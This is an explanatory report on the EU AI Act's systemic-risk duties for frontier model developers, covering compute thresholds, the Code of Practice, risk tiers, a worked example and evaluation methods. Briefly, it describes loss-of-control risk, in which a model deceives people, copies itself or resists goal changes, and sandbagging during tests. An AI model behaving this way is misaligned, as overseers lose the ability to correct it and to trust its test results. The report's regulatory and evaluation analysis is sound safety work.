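# Systemic-risk obligations for frontier AI developers: evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity

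## Who is covered and what the law requires

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers the models these products are built on. Article 55, in that chapter, requires companies that provide the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their infrastructure secure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies through its AI Office. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out procedures, deadlines and documents for meeting these duties.

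### Models, providers and systemic risk

Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*, an online copy of the article with the Act's definitions inserted, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

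This definition has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. (A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and the total over a training run is the model's training compute.) According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission enforces the Act based on its own reading.

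Under the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, a provider is anyone that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints with the latest amendments, covers providers both inside and outside the Union. According to the European Commission, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

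Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service, a programming interface or an app that contains the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes. It applies only if the process is not essential to a product or service for others, the process does not affect people's rights, and the model is not one with systemic risk. The exception therefore does not cover the most capable models, but it is disputed whether the duties apply to a model that its developer has not released at all.

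The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the chain of products built on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes these as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Because the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, a harm that any small model could cause equally well seems to fall outside the definition, no matter how bad it is.

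### The compute threshold

A general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because there is no agreed way to measure this, the law uses training compute as a proxy. Under the consolidated text in the Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

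Engineers estimate training compute with a simple product:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. About two (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model processes the token, and about four more occur when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter.

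For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the product is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold, so the presumption applies. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text, the product is 6.3 × 10^24, so the presumption does not apply. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

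This estimate is a minimum, however, because the Act counts cumulative compute. Its recital 111 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If later rounds of training added 3.7 × 10^24 operations to the 70-billion model, a little under 60 per cent of the main run, it would also reach the threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation counts only the active parameters.

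The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in the class. Compute is a useful criterion because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is a poor measure of ability, since better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Article 51 therefore requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the figure as "currently under review", but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

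### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. A company that has planned a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations arguably knows before the run begins that its model will meet the condition. If a provider fails to notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model anyway, the Commission may designate it as a systemic-risk model.

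The provider may submit a rebuttal with the notification. The rebuttal must show, with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", that although the model meets the condition, it exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's FAQ, a provider may also argue that the model falls short of the most advanced models despite its training compute. This might apply if the training run went badly, or if the model was large by the standards of an earlier year.

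Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the day the model crossed the threshold. A company that relied on its rebuttal and did no risk assessment in the meantime would be in breach for the whole period.

The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts set up under the Act. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the types of input and output, and the model's reach among business users. The provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds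 the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### The four duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55(1) adds four duties for models with systemic risk, and the European Commission sets them out in nearly the words of the statute:

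1. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider has to document it.
2. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether these lie in the development of the model, its placing on the market or its use.
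3. It must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay".
4. It must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 sets few measurable requirements. It does not specify an acceptable level of risk, the number of days allowed for reporting an incident, or the class of attacker that security must withstand. It uses the words "adequate", "possible" and "undue" instead, which is why so much depends on the Code.

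Developers who release a systemic-risk model as open source must still meet all four obligations: evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act does contain an open-source exception, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Providers who publish a model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies. The exception covers only these two general duties, and the same paragraph withdraws it for models with systemic risk. A developer that lets anyone download a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations therefore has the same four obligations as one that keeps its model behind a paid service.

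### A gap for specialised models

Both routes into the class apply only to general-purpose models, so a dangerous narrow model can fall outside Article 55. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that this has already happened with ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research.

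The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and argues that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. It finds support in the legal text both for and against treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, and ESM3 would meet these criteria. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences among the types of input and output. But under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model should generate language, on the ground that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason in ways no other medium does. ESM3 neither reads nor writes human language, and the guidelines list models of physical systems among their examples of models that are not general-purpose.

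The legal argument looks sound. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate "a general-purpose AI model", so designation alone cannot bring a model into scope if it does not meet that definition. The evidence of danger is weaker. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that they rated the steps using their own judgement and the model's documentation, without experiments. They also cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

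They also misstate the training compute of the smallest ESM3 as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the indicator for general-purpose models. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the model would have needed about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, unless training went through the data some 165 times. The larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the freely downloadable model, which worries them most, fails to meet the compute part of the Commission's indicator as well as the language part, and the gap is wider than they claim.

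They propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly enough to include ESM3 and then designate it. It could also rewrite the language criterion in its guidelines, which it can do without anyone else's consent. The legislature could amend Article 51 so that designation no longer depends on generality, or the EU could use other instruments, such as export controls on dual-use goods. Of these, they favour designation together with new guidelines. When the Act was open for amendment in July 2026, the legislature left Article 51 unchanged.

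### What the Code of Practice can prove

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice through a multi-stakeholder process, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns Article 55. Signatories to that chapter make ten commitments: to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, identify systemic risks, analyse those risks, decide whether they are acceptable, implement safety mitigations, implement security mitigations, write a Model Report, allocate responsibility for risk within the company, report serious incidents, and keep records and publish summaries where necessary.

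The chapter uses two standards to judge conduct. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept among themselves as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risk at a given time. "State of the art" goes further, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. Where the Code asks for state-of-the-art work, as it does for model evaluations, a company cannot defend its work by showing that it did what its competitors do.

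Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until there is a harmonised standard, a technical norm that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the Code's statement of objectives, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only harmonised standards carry the stronger "presumption of conformity", a term of art in EU product law which means that regulators will assume a company that follows the standard complies with the Act. Commentators often overstate the effect of signing, as CSET did when it wrote that the Code offers this presumption.

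In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed any remaining doubt about the legal effect of codes of practice. Recital 41 states that this effect is limited and that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". For this reason, the regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit, and publishes the result. The Commission and the Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate. This means that a company which does what the Code describes has a suitable way to show compliance, but it does not establish whether any particular company has done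 so.

Article 53(4) still refers to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", although the amendment removed formal approval. The sensible reading, given in Recital 41, is that providers may rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

A signatory gets a lighter administrative burden and more certainty about what the AI Office expects. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Most of the providers concerned have signed.

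### The timetable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission gained enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that technical compliance dialogues, which the AI Office has held with providers since 2025, remain its "first tool of choice", and that the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

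Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All four of CSET's examples belong to this older group, since CSET was writing in July 2025. The provider of a successor released in September 2025 owed all four duties from the start, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus did not change any of these dates. It also left Articles 51, 52, 53 and 55 and the transitional rule for older models unchanged. Headlines about a delay to the AI Act refer to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which the Omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

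## How a developer decides whether a model's risk is acceptable

Article 55 does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) does not set a level either, but it gives signatories a procedure for setting one. The company writes down in advance how much risk it will accept and why, then assesses each model's risk against that level. If the risk is too high, the company may not go ahead until it has addressed the risk and reassessed the model.

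Commitment 1 covers the Safety and SecurityFramework, the document that contains the company-wide rules. Under Commitments 2, 3 and 4, the company applies those rules to each model by identifying its risks, analysing each one, and deciding whether they are acceptable.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model is like:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, usually shortened to CBRN. The model might make it much easier for people to obtain or use such weapons, or make an attack or accident much worse.
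- Loss of control. People might lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for instance because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- Cyber offence. The model might enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, by finding software flaws automatically or writing the code that exploits them.
- Harmful manipulation. Someone might use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

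The company must then look for further risks. It starts by listing candidates under the five areas of harm in the legal definition of systemic risk, which include public health and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material. For this list, the company draws on general research, incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

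A candidate risk counts as systemic only if it meets the full legal definition. The developer also considers whether the risk grows with the model's abilities or number of users, whether the harm could occur quickly, lead to other harms or be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate damage.

This filter can exclude serious harms that smaller models could also cause, such as marking women down when ranking job applicants. A company could not exclude cyber offence for that reason, because it is one of the four specified risks, which do not have to pass the filter.

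*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) traces this difference to a dispute during the drafting. Some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme risks to society. Others wanted equal attention for harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which may be more likely now, although companies find their cost harder to estimate. The paper criticizes the final list of four risks for barely mentioning fundamental rights, except under manipulation. That describes the list fairly, but every signatory must still look for risks to fundamental rights. The drafting left each company to decide whether those risks matter for a given model.

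### From scenarios to an estimate

For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios in which the harm might occur. It then models the risk by setting out each step from the AI model to the harm. Security engineers would call this threat modelling, but Samwald and colleagues avoid the term because it has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.

Some of the evidence comes from published research, incident databases, the abilities of competing products, interviews with experts and surveys of the public. The rest comes from tests of the model itself, for which the Code has separate standards.

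The company must then estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may express the result as a label such as "moderate", as a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as ranges of percentages and euros. Because the Code accepts all of these, two companies can assess the same danger and produce results that cannot be compared. For example, "unlikely" may mean one chance in five to one company and one in a thousand to another.

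### Risk tiers and the safety margin

For the four specified risks, the company must decide whether a risk estimate is acceptable by comparing it with a set of measurable risk tiers. It must define each tier by what the model can do, though it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or the estimated risk. The set must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

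The Framework must outline the safeguards each tier requires. Together with the rule about an unreached tier, this means the company must decide how to handle a more dangerous model before it has one ready to sell. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps both acceptable. The overall judgement matters because a model could be just within the limit on each of the four specified risks and still be too dangerous overall.

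A test score below a tier does not settle the matter, because the company has to add a safety margin. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

1. The risk may change after the assessment, for example because further training makes the model more capable.
2. The assessment may be wrong. Testers may have failed to draw out the model's full abilities, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate before.
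3. The safeguards may fail because someone gets around them, switches them off or subverts them.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no formula for it, so the company works out the size.

The company must also forecast in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on estimates made jointly with other companies. The company must give its reasons, including its assumptions and uncertainties. If it expects to reach a tier within a year, it will have difficulty justifying not having started on the safeguards for that tier.

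### Proceeding or stopping

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with developing, selling or using a model, including internally, only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or foreseeably soon will not be, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance steps before it proceeds. It must also keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.

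The measure makes no exception for a company whose competitors have already released an equally dangerous model. Some in the industry want Frameworks to allow a "marginal-risk" clause, which would let a company release a riskier model if comparably unsafe models were already available. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office and signatories discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026. A German trade article, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, reports that the AI Office would accept them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The AI Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

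The Code's wording gives such clauses some support. It describes cyber offence partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", and a company can argue that its model has not lowered a barrier that another model had already removed. But the Code's own rule for comparing models weighs against these clauses. A company can get lighter testing and reporting duties by showing that its model is no riskier than a reference model, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable. It would be odd if a competitor's model that was too dangerous to justify lighter testing could still justify a release.

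### Light tests and full assessments

A company does not have to complete the whole cycle every time it changes a model. During development and after release, it runs lighter tests at trigger points chosen and justified in its Framework. It might run them after a set time or amount of training compute, at a new stage of development, or when the model gains users or tools. These trigger points are separate from the legal threshold of 10^25 operations. The tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards for evaluation. If they suggest a problem, the company has to look more closely or begin a full assessment.

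The developer must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. It must repeat the assessment when it has reason to think its earlier justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a material gain in the model's abilities. For its most capable models, it normally repeats the assessment at least every six months. It may reuse any parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate.

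Proportionality, a binding principle of EU law, limits how far a regulator can push a company from light tests to heavy ones. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply the principle's three conditions to model testing. (Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.) A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, which depends on the test's realism, sensitivity, specificity and rigour. It is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

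They illustrate this with three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the segments of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap to run. If a model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger.
- BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. It takes more effort to set up.
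- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws, and seems to be the most expensive of the three.

Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might ask for the cheap test first, and for the others only if there are signs of higher risk. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, also recommends reserving the most rigorous and costly safety tests for some models. Its plan combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks, although the Centre acknowledges that such benchmarks are still in development.

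Mougan and colleagues found no clear scientific method for determining when requiring a test is proportionate. Without one, a regulator and a company can agree on all three conditions and still disagree about whether a particular test is worth the burden.

### An invented example

In this example, a company is training a model called Tern. The company, the model and all the figures are invented. The company's Framework uses a private set of 200 tasks for cyber offence. In each task, the model has to find an unknown flaw in an open-source program and write code that exploits it, without hints.

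| Tier | Tasks solved | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% or more | Training to refuse harmful requests; monitoring of accounts |
| 2 | 30% or more | Tier 1 safeguards, plus filters that stop the public from using the model to write exploits |
| 3 | 60% or more | No public access |

The company's previous model came out six months ago. It solved 12 per cent of the tasks and is in Tier 1.

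Halfway through training, Tern reaches a trigger point and the company runs a lightweight automated test that gives the model hints. Tern passes most of the test, which the previous model mostly failed. The company can no longer rule out that Tern is dangerous, so it prepares harder tests for the full assessment.

One scenario in that assessment concerns criminals who cannot find software flaws on their own. They use Tern to find one in a file-transfer program, break into hospitals and demand a ransom. The company asks security experts to estimate each step. They expect 20 such groups to try in a year. One in four would find a usable flaw, one in five of those would build a reliable attack before anyone repaired it, and one in ten of those would cause more than €100 million of damage. The expected number of such attacks per year is therefore:

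20 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.1

That is one attack every ten years. The Framework accepts no more than one every twenty, so Tern fails this criterion.

Tern solves 44 of the 200 tasks, or 22 per cent, which is below the Tier 2 threshold. The company then adds its margin. Outside testers have typically got 5 percentage points more out of its models than its own staff have, so it adds 5 points for abilities the tests may have missed. It adds another 6 for what Tern might gain from new tools and further training. The total is 33 per cent, so the company has to treat Tern as a Tier 2 model. Because Tern has only the Tier 1 safeguards, Measure 4.2 bars its release.

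The company builds the filters and repeats the cycle. Specialists make 200 attempts to get past them and succeed four times, or 2 per cent. The company doubles this to 4 per cent to allow for more skilful attackers, which is the part of the margin that covers failing safeguards. But a criminal group will probably try more than once. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

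1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 0.34

So the filters would still let about a third of the groups through. The expected number of attacks falls from 0.1 to 0.034 a year, or one every 29 years, which is within the company's limit. Once the company also finds the other risks and the overall risk acceptable, it can release Tern with the filters in place.

The company now has to forecast when one of its models will reach Tier 3. Scores rose from 12 to 22 per cent in six months. They will reach 60 per cent in about 23 months if they keep rising in a straight line, or in about 14 months if they follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which is steepest in the middle. The company can give both dates as a range, but it has to explain the assumptions behind them.

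### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a signatory to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The signatory can choose its own arrangement, but under the Code it is presumed to have met this requirement if it follows the arrangement below, as appropriate to its risks.

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
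| Ownership | Manage the models' risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners, check their work and carry out risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Report to the board or independent body on whether the process is adequate | A senior auditor or relevant sub-committee, with outside help as appropriate |

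Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler versions, such as a single board member in place of a committee.

Under this arrangement, the head of product may own the risk of a model that he or she also wants to launch. The person who can change the product has to answer for its risks, even though this looks like a conflict of interest, and other people provide the checks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends a similar structure, the "three lines of defence", with researchers in the first line, risk managers in the second and internal auditors in the third.

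The Standards Profile gives the risk manager more independence than the Code does. In the Profile, the second line reports to the board or its risk committee. The Code places the equivalent person among the company's executives and does not require a direct line to the board or a veto over releases. A chief risk officer who thinks Tern's margin is too small could therefore lose the argument to colleagues who want to launch it, and the board might learn of the disagreement only through the auditors.

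The rest of Commitment 8 is meant to make this less likely. The company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of such a culture include staff who feel able to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who report concerns to the authorities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that leadership and incentives often affect how risk policies work in practice. Outsiders will find leadership and incentives much harder to check than an organisation chart.

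The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment and sets priorities for companies. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for assigning them. Its interpretation considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of the rules, proportionality, and *effet utile*, the principle that EU rules should be read in a way that gives them practical effect. On that approach, a company would find it hard to defend appointing a chief risk officer but withholding the test results. The report also compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

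### The objection that companies set their own limits

The main objection to this system is that the company being judged also chooses the standard. If Tern's developer had set Tier 2 at 35 per cent and accepted one major attack every ten years, it could have sold the same model without filters, on the same test results.

The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the final Code is less detailed than earlier drafts about what a company's risk framework should include, and relies more on general principles. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so their results are hard to compare, and regulators will struggle to notice if one company has set a much lower standard than another.

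METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a template for a Framework based mainly on the Code. METR says it does not believe the template is state of the art or "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company can therefore have a document with all the expected headings and still have inadequate safeguards. This does not prove that a company could comply with the Code and remain unsafe, since METR also warns that the template may not fully comply.

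The Code requires companies to defend their choices. They must justify the tiers in the Framework. In the report on each model, they must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what margin they used, how they reached their decision and what would make the justification fail. They must keep records of key decisions for the AI Office. They must also review the Framework at least once a year after release, including any occasions when they did not follow it, and explain every change they make to it. If Tern's developer moved Tier 2 from 30 to 35 per cent just before launch, it would have to record the change, give a reason and send the new version to the AI Office.

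The AI Office can reject the reason, because the Code requires the company's criteria to be "appropriate", which it defines in terms of the purpose of assessing and mitigating risk. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's enforcement actions.

These powers will probably work best when a company has no unreached tier, cannot measure its tiers or has left out the margin, because the AI Office can easily object to those faults. Showing that 35 per cent is too high, or that one major attack every ten years is too many, is much harder because neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure for comparison. The AI Office would need its own experts and evidence to do that. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is already being criticised over the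 pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

More detailed guidance would help both sides. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents from several jurisdictions and finds detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessments but "insufficient operational guidance" on how to carry them out. The finding is about AI regulation in general, but it fits the Code's treatment of tiers well. The Code requires a company to have a measurable tier for cyber offence but doesn't specify which test to use, what score should count as dangerous, or how many points to add for abilities the testers may have missed.

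## How models must be evaluated

The fictional company in the previous section chose Tern's risk tier from a test score. If it had designed the test tasks badly, or withheld tools that criminals would use, it would have compared an inaccurate score with its tiers. Article 55(1)(a) only outlines the duty to evaluate, and Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provide the detail. In 2025, CSET called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

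### What makes a test rigorous

A company's tests may examine the model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) or its effects on the world. They must cover the types of input and output that are relevant to the risk. If a novice could photograph a failing cell culture and ask a model what went wrong, a text-only test would leave part of the risk unmeasured.

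Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks. They look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities, which a fixed test can miss because it only measures what its designers thought of in advance.

Appendix 3.1 sets the quality standard for a full assessment, "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

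- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting. A company can show this with large enough samples, by keeping test questions out of the training data, by repeating the test under varied conditions, and by reading what the model actually did.
- External validity means that the result is a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Evidence for this includes a record of how the test environment differs from the real world.
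- Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Independent repetition can show this, as can giving the AI Office enough of the data and code.

A company will often have to trade off qualities such as realism and repeatability when it evaluates a model. An attack on a small simulated network is easy to rerun, but a hospital's network looks quite different. A live exercise against a copy of a hospital's systems is more realistic but much harder to repeat.

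### Drawing out the model's full abilities

The same model can score very differently depending on how long it is allowed to work and what software surrounds it. Elicitation means finding the conditions in which it performs best. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation so that the company neither underestimates the model by accident nor lets it deceive testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Elicitation methods include allowing more computation per answer, improving the prompts, fine-tuning the model, and building better scaffolding, the software that lets a model run code, use tools and keep notes.

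The Code sets two minimum levels. First, the testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the company's risk scenarios. Tern's scenario involved criminals who could not find software flaws themselves but could download ready-made scaffolding and run the model thousands of times, so the testers have to do both. If another scenario involved a foreign intelligence service, the testers would need far more skill and computing power.

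Second, the testers must test the model in the way the company expects people to use it. If the company is planning or even considering building Tern into a coding assistant that can run programs, the testers must give Tern equivalent tools. The same applies to uses the company knows of for similar models, unless it can rule them out for Tern.

A company cannot use a scenario with unskilled attackers to justify weak testing, because the general requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation still applies.

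### The main methods and what they can show

Question sets are the cheapest method. The company gives the model a list of questions with known answers and counts the correct answers. The results are easy to repeat and to compare between models, but question sets mostly measure knowledge. In biology, for example, a model can explain how to keep cells alive to a user who still can't do it.

In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a goal, and has to work through many steps without help. The three software-flaw tests in the previous section are examples. Agent tasks show what a model can do by itself, but they cost more to build and run, and they give the model more opportunities to cheat.

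In red-teaming, people or other models try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. This is the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires, and companies also use it to stress-test their safeguards. One success proves that the behaviour is possible, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it is not, because a more skilful attacker might have succeeded.

Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who do not. They come closest to measuring how much more harm someone could do with the model's help, which is the question behind many risk scenarios. But the studies take months, and because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, they use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

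The Code's examples also include simulations, "model organisms" (models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so they can study it) and stand-in tasks for classified material. Companies may choose any method that suits the model and the risk.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a company runs an attack task 50 times and the model fails every time. The company might conclude that the model cannot do it. But a model with a small chance of success on each try will often fail 50 times in a row. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no successes in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

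(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The model could therefore succeed about 6% of the time. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Runs with no success | Highest true rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same formula gives the number of runs a company needs to notice a rare behaviour. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. With 50 tries it is only 78%. At a true rate of one in a thousand, 50 tries would produce no successes about 95% of the time, yet a million uses after release would produce about a thousand.

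Sampling error affects ordinary scores too. Tern solved 22% of 200 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the company could have written, the 95% range is about 16 to 28%. Tern's safety margin of 11 percentage points did not account for this error. That made no difference for Tern, which was in Tier 2 anyway. But a model that solved 18% would reach 29% with the same margin, just below the 30% threshold for Tier 2, even though its sampling error is about 5 points either way.

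These calculations assume that runs are independent, which is optimistic. Fifty runs of one task provide little evidence about other tasks, and a model that misunderstands the instructions may fail all 50 for the same reason.

### Time, people and access

More runs take more money and time, and Appendix 3.4 requires the company to provide both. The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, such as virology or network security. The Code lists three signs of suitable expertise: a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, and three years' work in the field.

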